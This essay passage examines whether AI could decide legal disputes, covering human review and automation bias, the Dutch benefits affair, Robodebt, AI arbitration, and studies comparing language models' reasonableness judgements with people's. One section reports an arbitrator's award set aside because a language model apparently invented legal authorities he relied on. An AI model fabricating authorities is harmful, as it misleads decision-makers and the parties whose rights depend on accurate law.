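Automatic referral would help people who don't appeal. If 200 of 10,000 claims deserve an exception, and the program flags 140 of them along with 490 others, a reviewer reads 630 files instead of 10,000 and misses 60 deserving people. But the program would then have to identify possible exceptions, a task the compromise was meant to leave to humans, and whether anyone can specify the signs of an exceptional case is a hard question.

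Human approval of every decision would take over 800 hours at five minutes a file, or more than twenty working weeks, although it seems the safest design. Sir Geoffrey Vos, Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, discussed human review in his Lehane lecture in Sydney in August, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026). He thinks a judge with 1,000 machine decisions to check will inevitably end up approving them because of pressure of time and money. He says he finds the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the hardest part of the subject.

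### How people work with a machine's advice

Even a reviewer with enough time might approve too much. Crootof gives examples from other fields where people supervise machines. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system trusted it too much in 2003, and it twice fired on friendly forces. Pilots became worse at interpreting unusual data and keeping track of their position after airlines introduced autopilots. A judge who only checks drafts might likewise lose the ability to write a good judgment. If judges attract more criticism when they depart from the program's advice, they have another reason to follow it.

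Trusting the program too little also causes problems. A judge who follows its sound advice on some days and ignores it on others may be less predictable than a judge who has no program, which would add to the inconsistency that automation was supposed to reduce.

Crootof thinks people learn how far to trust a machine by seeing it succeed and fail, but a court can't let it fail on real litigants to train judges. The court could instead plant invented cases with known mistakes among the real ones, as airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine, and measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch. This would work better for plain errors than for equity, since experts disagree about which cases deserve an exception.

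Appeals have an advantage over having an official approve the machine's drafts, because the judge hears from someone with a strong motive to find the flaw in the decision, while the official has to find it alone. The best arrangement may therefore be to allow appeals and also check a random sample of the decisions that nobody appeals. Neither helps much if the reviewer lacks the power to change the result or believes she lacks it.

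### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare in advance and checks their claims afterwards. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. For years, the authority reclaimed a whole year's allowance from parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance was €8,000, and a mother could prove payments of only €9,500. The authority would demand all €8,000 back. If it had reduced her allowance in proportion to the missing payments, she would have owed €400.

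The practice drove many thousands of families into debt. A Dutch parliamentary committee investigated and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), reported in 2024 and blamed all three branches of the state.

Part of the harshness came from the legislature, which had passed a strict law with no general hardship clause. Parents had to repay in full any sum that the authority reclaimed. But officials chose to read the law as meaning that a parent should lose the whole allowance over a small gap in the proof. The law didn't state this, and the 2020 committee concluded that it had not compelled that reading. Officials also treated whole groups of parents as suspected fraudsters, stopped their payments, and refused many of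 them an affordable repayment plan. In 2017, one of the authority's legal advisers warned that it had acted wrongly in a major fraud case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors didn't act on the advice.

Parents could appeal to human judges, and many did. The highest court for these cases, a division of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing practice for years because it thought the law left no room for anything milder. On 23 October 2019 it reinterpreted the existing law, holding that the authority could base the allowance on the costs a parent had actually paid and had to weigh the consequences for the parent before reclaiming money. In 2021 the court published a review of its own rulings and acknowledged that it had followed the strict interpretation for too long.

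Software played a smaller part than many retellings suggest. The authority used a risk model to choose which applications officials should check, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator found this unlawful and discriminatory. The model helped determine who came under suspicion, which was a serious wrong, but it didn't set the amount parents had to repay.

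The affair weakens the case for relying on human review to supply equity. Judges heard the parents' pleas, saw their hardship and still ruled against them. If a program had made the original decisions and the same judges had heard the appeals, the results before October 2019 would have been much the same. A right to a human hearing helps only if the law gives the human some discretion and the human is willing to use it.

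### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied much more on software. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to recover welfare payments it thought people had received by under-reporting their income. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

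Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The program would apply that average to every fortnight, including those in which she had reported no income, and calculate a debt. She had reported everything correctly, but the government would pursue her for the money unless she could prove it with old payslips, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed.

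Averaging couldn't establish what a person had earned in any particular fortnight, so by itself it couldn't prove a debt under Australian law. The government conceded this in November 2019 in a case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued. In 2021, the Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that government lawyers had raised doubts about its legality before it began.

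Robodebt was more than a failure of equity. The woman in the example needed no exception, because the ordinary rule, correctly applied, showed that she owed nothing. A system that reserved human review for people who accepted that the rule applied but pleaded hardship would not have given her the review she needed. Reviewers must also be able to ask whether the program is applying the law at all.

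Some people did appeal, and from 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where the decisions would have been public, and kept using the method against everybody else. Appeals can protect people who don't bring them only if somebody has the duty to look for patterns in the successful ones and the authority to stop the program.

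### AI arbitration

Private arbitration is the obvious place to try dividing the work between machines and humans, because the parties can agree to it. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit arbitration provider, introduced a tool it calls the AI Arbitrator. The association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The tool handles two-party, documents-only construction disputes, and both parties must opt in. Vos mentions a cap on the value of claims but found it unclear whether this was $25,000 or $50,000.

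The parties submit their arguments and evidence, the tool summarizes them, and both sides can correct the summaries. The tool then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page says that "a human arbitrator always decides the outcome". Of the three designs, this is human approval of every decision. The parties never see the tool's analysis or its draft award, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

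There is little evidence about its performance. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not yet produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must consent to its use. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers reluctant to be the first to use it. The American Arbitration Association has since published what it calls early results, with cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less, but it did not give the number of cases. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the Association expected a larger time saving, with cases of 60–75 days taking 30–45. None of these figures measures the quality of the awards.

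The Association also offers a simulator, based on the same tool, that people can use before filing a case to predict how an arbitrator might see it. This could encourage settlements, but it could also let a party redraft its story until the prediction improves, the kind of rehearsal that worried Volokh.

An arbitrator in Quebec went further than the Association's rules would allow. He relied on legal authorities that a language model had apparently invented, and the province's Superior Court set his award aside in April 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this was apparently the first time a state court had set aside an award drafted by AI. The court held that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026). Sookman (2026) traces the ruling to the maxim that whoever decides must hear the case,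 since parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* makes clear that the court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI.

Invented authorities exposed the Quebec arbitrator's delegation. An arbitrator who approved a competent draft without thinking about it would have delegated just as much, but might never be found out. In California, a man who lost to the games company Valve accused his arbitrator of having ChatGPT decide the dispute. According to Bloomberg Government, a federal court dismissed his challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation.

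A version of a California bill described in the Daily Journal forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. The newspaper's contributor thought this would make the Association's tool virtually unusable in the state, and a California Assembly analysis lists the Association as an opponent. The ban on delegation remained as the bill neared enactment, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*, and California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) reports that both houses sent the bill to the governor in late August. How much the ban would prohibit depends on whether writing a first draft counts as part of deciding.

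### Software in the courts

Businesses already let software settle disputes. Vos reports that eBay resolves 60 million disagreements a year between buyers and sellers, 90% of them without human intervention. Courts have been much slower to do so. He notes that most countries have neither built nor tested the special models they would need for machine-made judgments, and that the Chinese system for advising on criminal sentences keeps a human involved.

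German courts come closest to this division of labour in their payment-order procedure, which predates language models. A creditor applies for an order, and a computer largely processes the application without anyone examining whether the debt exists. The debtor has two weeks to object, and an objection can take the dispute to an ordinary court. This is cheap and sensible for undisputed bills. But if Smith's debtor mislaid the letter, the creditor could collect twice without a judge ever hearing about the promise. The program applies no standard of reasonableness and grants no exceptions, so it provides little evidence about whether software could do either.

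Estonia's "robot judge", the best-known example of a court run by AI, doesn't exist. In 2019 *Wired* reported that the country was designing a program to decide claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. Crootof opens her article with the story, and other legal scholars have repeated it. Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied it in 2022, saying it was not developing an AI judge for small claims or any other court procedure.

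### Who may decide

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, allows AI to advise judges but classes as high-risk the systems that help a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. It treats similar systems in arbitration and mediation the same way. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system effectively and can disregard or reverse its output. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which is Crootof's worry about overtrust. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble adds that humans must still make the final decisions. As passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

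Vos wants judges to use AI widely but opposes machine-made judgments unless the parties have given fully informed consent. He relies on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal". He doubts that an AI could ever be one, though he acknowledges that some disagree. He expects litigants to consent to machine judgments once the machines prove reliable, perhaps starting with calculating damages for injuries or valuing shares. He also thinks people will probably come to accept machine decisions in small disputes at first instance, and asks whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge.

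That appeal could matter legally as well as politically. The European Court of Human Rights has long allowed officials who aren't independent tribunals to make the first decision on people's rights, provided that a court with full powers can review it. A government could argue that a program may make the first decision on the same condition. The argument would be much weaker if the reviewing court could check only whether the program had followed its rules, because a person pleading for equity accepts that it did.

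Other senior judges are warier. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, calls his own approach "relatively conservative" and, in Vos's account, worries about biased training data, invented material and language models that answer confidently but abandon their answers when challenged. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, would let judges use AI to manage large volumes of documents but never to replace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he thinks a judge must empathise with people's "failings and their follies", and that moral and emotional responses are part of judging. This applies to ordinary cases as well as exceptional ones, so he would presumably reject a neat division between them. He also predicts that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human.

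### Whether people find a machine judge less fair

Researchers can test Sumption's prediction, at least in part. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to judge the fairness of fictional proceedings. In their first experiment, each of 1,710 people read one story about a man named John, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail before a drugs trial, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and lost in every version.

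The researchers also randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and how the decision was reasoned. The story presented both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. The reasoning either followed a flowchart, so that John could work out how much each factor had counted, or was too complex to describe simply. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

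| Change to the story | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Understandable reasoning instead of opaque reasoning | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People rated the machine about half a point less fair than the human judge. A hearing and understandable reasoning each raised the machine's rating by roughly a quarter of a point, so an algorithm that offered both scored about as well as a human who offered neither. But they also raised the human's rating, and the researchers detected no difference in the size of the gains. Most of the gap remains if the human judge also offers both. The comparison therefore favours machines mainly where the alternative is a hurried official who decides from written submissions alone.

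The experiment tested whether John could trace the reasoning, which isn't quite the same as giving him better reasons. Chen and colleagues didn't show participants a written judgment, and they ran the study before people were used to language models that could write one. None of the participants had a case of their own at stake.

The researchers also asked why people thought the algorithm was less fair. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, and doubts about whether it had considered all the facts for about 27%. The belief that it understood John's perspective less well accounted for 12%, and the feeling that he had less of a voice for only 2%. These shares depend on statistical assumptions that the experiment couldn't test. Still, they suggest that Sumption is right that people are reluctant but may be wrong about why. If the main doubt is about accuracy, a public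 record of accurate decisions could reduce it.

The comparison between the three stories matters most for the proposal to give machines the routine cases. The camera dispute depended on whether a lens was smudged, while the sentence required a moral judgement about a man's character and the stress he was under. If people thought machines belonged only in routine cases, the gap should have been much smaller for the camera. It was about 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for the sentence, a difference well within what chance could produce.

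None of the stories combined a machine with a human reviewer. Crootof cites a separate study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people saw automated decisions as less legitimate, but that human oversight restored the lost legitimacy. This finding gives the view some support, although a reviewer who approved every draft without reading it might reassure the public just as well, as long as nobody knew.

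## Do language models judge reasonableness as people do?

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, doubts about accuracy explained more of people's distrust of a machine judge than any other factor measured. Accuracy is hard to define for a standard such as reasonable care, because nobody can look up the right answer. But American law leaves much of the decision about what is reasonable to jurors, so researchers have asked ordinary people for their judgments and then asked language models the same questions.

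### Between the average and the ideal

In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) tested whether people equate the reasonable with what is common or with what is good. In the last of three online experiments, 217 people estimated thirteen quantities that a court might have to assess, such as how long a customer has to return a product. One group estimated the average amount, a second the ideal amount and a third the reasonable amount. A fourth group also estimated the reasonable amount, after reading instructions to imagine they were on a jury.

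One question was how many weeks a person has to wait for a criminal trial. People's mean answers were 17.1 weeks for the average wait, 6.9 for the ideal and 11.0 for the reasonable, so they thought a reasonable wait was shorter than average but longer than ideal. The imaginary jurors said 9.6 weeks. The jurors' answers fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities, when about four would be expected by chance. One exception was the time needed to think over a risky business offer, where the reasonable amount was 33 hours and the ideal was 32.

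A formula that combined the average and the ideal, with more weight on the ideal, predicted the jurors' answers better than either did alone. This fits Baron Alderson's definition, which includes both the ordinary and the prudent. Tobia argues that courts should also understand reasonableness as a mixture of the average and the ideal.

The experiment compared group means, so it doesn't show that each person mixes the usual and the ideal. A mean of ten weeks could also come from a group in which some people gave the usual wait and others gave the ideal one. Tobia considers a similar possibility, that people average different ideals, and finds that it fits the data poorly. But the results don't rule out a jury divided between people who think "reasonable" means normal and people who think it means good.

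### Model sessions as experimental subjects

A language model trained on law textbooks may recite the Hand formula when asked what is reasonable, which shows only that it has memorised the formula. If a researcher shows it two versions of a story side by side, it may infer which difference is supposed to matter and answer accordingly. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) proposes a way to avoid both problems and uses it to repeat three studies of lay judgement, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

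When a program contacts a model directly, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Arbel therefore assigns sessions at random to different versions of a story, as a medical trial assigns patients to treatments. In one version, 90% of people take a certain precaution, and in another, 10% do. A session cannot adjust its answer to fit another's, so if the average answers differ between versions, the changed detail must be responsible. Comparing differences also avoids assuming that a model's 6 out of 10 means the same as a person's.

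In many of the sessions, the model also plays a character, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old married homeowner who finished high school and leans Democrat. The characters are meant to add human variety and to make the model sound less like an expert than it usually does.

Thousands of independent sessions can show precisely how the eight models Arbel tested respond, but not how other models would. For conclusions about language models in general, his sample size is eight. The original studies had also appeared in law reviews before the models' training, so a model might recognise a story and recall what people said about it. Arbel acknowledges that he can't completely rule out such leaks.

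### Negligence, consent and a hidden fee

The first study repeats an experiment by Jaeger in which people read about accidents and rated the defendant's negligence. The stories varied in how many people take the precaution that the defendant skipped, and in whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. The second repeats a study by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers in which a customer buys a product only to earn reward points for a trip, and plans to give it to charity. In one version, the shop assistant lies about what the product is, passing off a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the assistant lies about the points.

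| What changed in the story | What participants rated | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% take the precaution, not 10% | Negligence (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | Negligence (21-point scale) | +1.11 | +4.41 |
| The lie is about the points, not the product | How much the lie mattered (1–7) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| The lie is about the points, not the product | How far the customer consented (1–7) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

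In Arbel's study, people judging reasonableness cared far more about whether others take a precaution than about whether it was worth its cost, and the effect of cost was small enough to be due to chance. Six of the seven models, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave more weight to common practice. Legal textbooks teach nearly the opposite, treating custom only as evidence of what is reasonable. Arbel concludes that the models learned from the way people talk about carelessness rather than from legal doctrine. Supporters of the learning approach would hope for this result.

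However, the models gave cost more relative weight than people did. Common practice counted about four and a half times as much as cost for people, though the human figure for cost is imprecise, and only about twice as much for the models. When the models answered without playing a character, the two effects were nearly equal (8.50 and 6.75). The difference between models and people would matter in a case where common practice and cost favor opposite verdicts, because the outcome then depends on how much each counts.

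In the consent study, people thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought he had consented more fully when told that lie. Legal doctrine would suggest that a more important lie does more damage to consent. People seem to feel that someone who knows what he is buying has agreed to buy it, even if he was cheated over the terms. Seven of the eight models reproduced each half of this pattern.

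But the models saw much less consent in both versions. When the lie was about the points, people's mean consent rating was 4.72 out of 7, while the models' was 2.42. If they had to answer yes or no, as a court might, people would tend to find consent in that version and models would tend not to, even though the change between versions moved both groups' ratings in the same direction. Arbel tentatively suggests that safety training makes models reluctant to find consent where there has been deception.

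The last study concerns a customer who relied on a promise of "no fee" and then found a charge of $2.99 per payment in the small print. All eight models rated a court as likely to enforce the fee, rated the customer's consent lower, and rated the fairness of the fee lowest. Lay people and people from elite law schools had both ranked the three in this order, so the ranking doesn't show which group the models resemble more. Five models' scores were closer to those of lay people and three to those of the legally trained, a split that could easily be due to chance. Playing a character moved six models' scores closer to those of lay people.

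Arbel says the models are better at answering "what tends to matter" than "how much should we adjust". He wants courts to use them roughly as they use dictionaries. His example is *Leonard v. Pepsico*, in which Judge Kimba Wood decided that no reasonable person would take seriously a television advertisement offering a fighter jet in exchange for Pepsi points. The advertisement was aimed at teenagers, so a judge in such a case could ask simulated teenagers how they understood it. She would disclose the model and the prompt, and could still overrule the answer. For that purpose, it may be enough to know the direction of an effect. A program that decides claims must also get its size right, since a defendant is liable only if his care falls below some level.

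### Twenty-five questions for 26 models

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked people and language models about 25 quantities, 13 of them from Tobia's experiment. About half of the 500 human participants estimated the reasonable amount, and the rest estimated the ideal one. Each of 26 models, from six companies, estimated the reasonable amount 20 times for every question. The table shows the median answers to six of the questions.

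| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant in order to remove them | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a police traffic stop takes | 12 | 15 |
| Months an employer may stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
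| Likelihood that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |

The models' answers differed detectably from people's on 23 of the 25 questions, but the differences were large on only four. No test found a difference on the questions about the length of a building delay and the number of inappropriate comments a colleague may make before being reported. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgements fairly well and that their typical answer was not "wildly divergent" on any question.

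That is hard to accept for detention. If the government held someone for sixty days, the typical person would think this was six times as long as is reasonable, while the typical model's answer would allow it. If one human answer and one model answer were picked at random, the model's would allow the longer detention about 94% of the time. A program could do well on most of these questions and still be unfit to decide how long someone may be detained.

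Patel and colleagues also see a tendency in the models to favour the government and companies. The models allow longer detentions, longer waits for trial and longer bans on working for competitors than people do, and they expect car makers to spend less on safety. But the researchers didn't design the questions to measure this, and some answers show the opposite. The models would let a city charge less for a permit to demonstrate in a park than people would, and they tolerate fewer data breaches at a technology company. The pollution question is ambiguous, since 30% could be a trusting forecast or a strict limit on what is acceptable.

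Some of the gaps may exist simply because the models were reproducing legal rules while people were saying what seemed fair to them. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove a person once a removal order is final, and the models' median was exactly 90. Nearly all the models also put the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat at 24 hours, which a California statute presumes to be reasonable. This would still be a failure to judge as people do, but it would come from reliance on written law rather than sympathy for the authorities.

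The study does not show how models or people would decide a case after hearing evidence. The models had to answer with a number and give no reasoning, so the study measured something like a first reaction. The questions also gave no facts about any particular case, although nobody could sensibly decide how long to detain a person without knowing why they were being held. The comparison is still fair because people answered the same questions.

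All 26 models date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since replaced many of them. Newer models might match people's judgments better, or might only have memorized more law. A next step would be to give full cases to current models and human jurors and ask both to explain their judgments.

### Whose judgement the models reflect

Critics have long complained that the reasonable person was really a reasonable man, and that courts presented the majority's habits as neutral. Arbel warns that language models may repeat this bias. Models learn by predicting text, so they favour common patterns over rare ones, and further training moves them towards what most people prefer.

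Patel and colleagues compared the models' patterns of answers across all 25 questions with those of different groups of people. The models answered more like men than women, more like white people than everyone else, more like people aged 45 or over than younger people, and more like graduates than people without a bachelor's degree. This was true of every family of models.

The differences were small, and the largest was for education. A set of answers drawn at random from graduates would be closer to the models' answers than a set drawn from non-graduates about 57% of the time. For men and women, the figure would be about 53%. The researchers drew thousands of simulated sets, so even tiny differences were statistically significant.

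The human groups differed detectably from one another on only three questions. Graduates gave higher figures than non-graduates for a lawyer's hourly fee, and all the model families gave answers closer to those of graduates. Men gave higher figures than women for a loan's interest rate and for the price of a permit to demonstrate. On the interest rate, four of the model families gave answers closer to those of men.

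This doesn't show that the models are neutral on the questions where groups are most likely to differ. Scholars have suggested that Black and white Americans may judge a police stop differently, and that men and women may judge a mistake about sexual consent differently. Patel and colleagues asked survey participants how long a traffic stop should take, but not whether the police had reason to make it. They also combined everyone who wasn't white into one group of roughly 65 people, too few to reveal disagreements within it. They plan to recruit more people from the groups with too few participants.

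Asking a model to play a member of a minority is a cheap alternative, but Arbel recommends it only as a check. The imitation is less reliable for narrower groups, and the model may fall back on a stereotype. He thinks officials should ask members of a minority directly when a decision heavily affects that group.

### What people do and what they approve of

If reasonableness lies between the average and the ideal, judging it requires information about both. Patel and colleagues didn't ask anyone for the average, so their study can't show whether the models' answers fall between the two. The other evidence about how models treat averages and ideals comes from outside the law.

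*Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 for the average and ideal amounts of various things, and separately for the first number that came to mind. For 24 of 36 topics, the spontaneous number was on the ideal side of the average. This looks like the human pattern, but some of the numbers make no sense. GPT-4 put average daily calories at 2,400 and the ideal at 2,000, but its spontaneous answers averaged 3.7. Many of its answers on other topics were also close to 3, which counts as a move towards the ideal whenever the ideal is low.

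Better evidence comes from comparing models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on responses that people approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) had 120 such before-and-after pairs predict about 10,000 choices that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion and cooperation. The version without the further training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

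Shapira and colleagues think the extra training pushes models towards behaviour that people approve of and away from things people actually do, such as bluffing and retaliating. The later versions did better in one-off games and simple lotteries, where people act more as theory recommends. None of this concerned law, but it suggests that the assistants courts would use may be better guides to what people approve of than to what they do. If so, they would suit a moral reading of reasonable care better than one based on average conduct. Arbel's models all had this extra training, and he suggests repeating his studies on models without it.

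Language models can predict much of what people approve of. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various behaviors are in different settings, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. In a later round, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

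These results bear on the conventional reading of reasonable care, which Sheppard in 2021 thought hard to automate. They suggest that finding out what a community expects has become much easier. The comparison favoured the models, because they had to estimate the average while people gave their own opinions. Averaging the ratings of twelve people would cancel out many of their individual errors, so a jury would be harder for the models to beat than any single participant.

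The models' mistakes were sometimes strange. GPT-4.5 predicted that people would rate reading in church at 2.7 out of 9, but they rated it 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of Bibles and hymn books. Models from different companies also tended to make the same mistakes, which weakens Volokh's suggestion that several independently designed programs vote on a case. A vote corrects an error only if most of the programs don't make it.

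### What agreement would prove

A future model that matched the surveys perfectly would be nearly enough to answer some legal questions. A court deciding whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, for example, wants to know how people understand the advertisement. Arbel contrasts such questions with tests that set a policy, like the Hand formula, and puts negligence in between because it depends on both what people would do and what they should do.

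In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". So a court can find firms negligent for skipping an inexpensive check that their whole trade skips. Jaeger's participants and Arbel's models both judged people much less harshly for skipping a precaution that few others take. A model that agreed with the public might therefore clear firms that are negligent under the law, although a jury might well do the same.

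A model can also reach the same judgment as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave people and models 500 short moral problems, some about whether an excuse for not doing something was reasonable and others about whether someone's expectation was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88–89% of all the problems, 88–94% of the excuses and 82–88% of the expectations.

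The participants also chose a reason for each answer. An excuse might be good because the duty was impossible to fulfil, for example, or bad because it had nothing to do with the duty. Two people chose the same reason for an excuse 63% of the time, and a person and a model did so 54% of the time. Weaker open models account for part of this modest gap. The three leading models agreed with one another more often (77%) than people did.

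The reason for a verdict matters when the facts change. If a tenant pays late because the landlord's office was closed, one juror might accept the excuse because the tenant couldn't pay, and another because the landlord caused the problem. If they then learn that the tenant could have paid online, the first juror should change her mind, but the second might not. A test that records only verdicts can't distinguish the two jurors unless it includes such a case. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge, so varying the facts is a better check than asking the model for its reason.

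### Disagreement

People disagree about what is reasonable, and a model that always gives the most common answer doesn't reflect that disagreement. In the study by Patel and colleagues, people's answers about a landlord's notice varied, but the models treated the standard as if it were a rule and gave nearly the same answer each time. The models' answers also clustered at $50 for a permit to demonstrate and at 5% of profits for safety features.

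The models' answers weren't always more uniform than people's, though. The researchers list the typical distance from the median for 22 of the questions. The models' answers were closer together than people's on 13, further apart on five and equally spread on four. For immigrant detention, the models' answers were typically 60 days from the median, while people's were eight days from it. However, these figures combine 26 models, and a court would probably use only one, whose answers are likely to vary less.

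Whether uniform answers are a fault depends on the purpose. Selden, who complained that equity varied with each Chancellor, would have welcomed them, and if two landlords in identical circumstances get different verdicts, one of them has a fair complaint. But a program that always gives the majority's answer hides how large the majority was. It finds a driver careless whether 99% of people think she was or only 55% do.

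A jury is sensitive to that difference. Suppose 70% of a community would find the driver careless and 30% would not. If a court picks twelve people at random, the chance that they all agree at the start is between 1% and 2%, so almost every jury would have to argue the matter out. In an American criminal trial, where a conviction must be unanimous, the minority can force the others to answer its objections or prevent a verdict. The 30% would have no such power if a program reported only the most common view.

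*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) simulates jurors separately, using models to play people with different backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. Ideology and affinity with the defendant influenced the simulated jurors, as they can influence real ones. The simulated jurors didn't deliberate, so the test doesn't show whether a minority could persuade the rest.

A simpler option is for the program to estimate how many people would find the conduct reasonable, and for the law to specify what follows when opinion is closely divided. The estimate would have to be reliable when people disagree, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that, on real-life moral dilemmas, models matched people well when most people agreed and failed to reflect the range of opinion when they didn't. The models also relied on fewer values than people did. Prompting them to consider a wider range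 of values substantially reduced the gap between models and people, so better instructions may solve part of the problem.

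## Do language models depart from the law when justice seems to require it?

A model that judged reasonable care exactly as jurors do might still be unable to set a rule aside when justice seems to require it, as in the case of the man with the iron ring. Researchers can test for this ability by giving a model a case in which the law favors one outcome and some other feature of the case favors the opposite outcome.

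Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began, to see whether a language model is a formalist or a realist. A formalist decides by the legal materials alone, however the result looks, while a realist also responds to fairness, policy or sympathy. The legal realists of the early twentieth century held that judges often decide in this second way, whatever reasons they give in their opinions.

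### A war crimes appeal

Two other legal scholars, Spamann and Klöhn, had adapted the case from a real appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and given it to 31 American federal judges and later to 91 law students. In the case, a man in a senior position had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. On appeal he argued that the prosecution had to prove he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes, not just towards the war.

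Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Participants received an earlier ruling that either required proof of specific direction, which favoured overturning the conviction, or made such proof unnecessary, which favoured upholding it. The defendant was either Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

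Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The trial judgment alone was about 164,000 words long, which exceeded the model's input limit, so the model worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
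| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Overturning | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Overturning | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent favoured the conviction and 76% when it opposed it. The students' share fell from 92% to 60%. The judges' share rose from 65% to 86%, the opposite of what following the precedent would produce, though with so few judges this could be chance. The defendant's character seems to have mattered more to the judges than the precedent did. They upheld 93% of Vuković's convictions and 56% of Horvat's, while character made no detectable difference to the students or to GPT-4o.

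GPT-4o was more likely to uphold the conviction when precedent supported it, but still upheld it in about three in four decisions when precedent went against it. This wasn't a legal error, because the precedent was persuasive, not binding. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leaned towards upholding the conviction because appeal courts usually uphold convictions.

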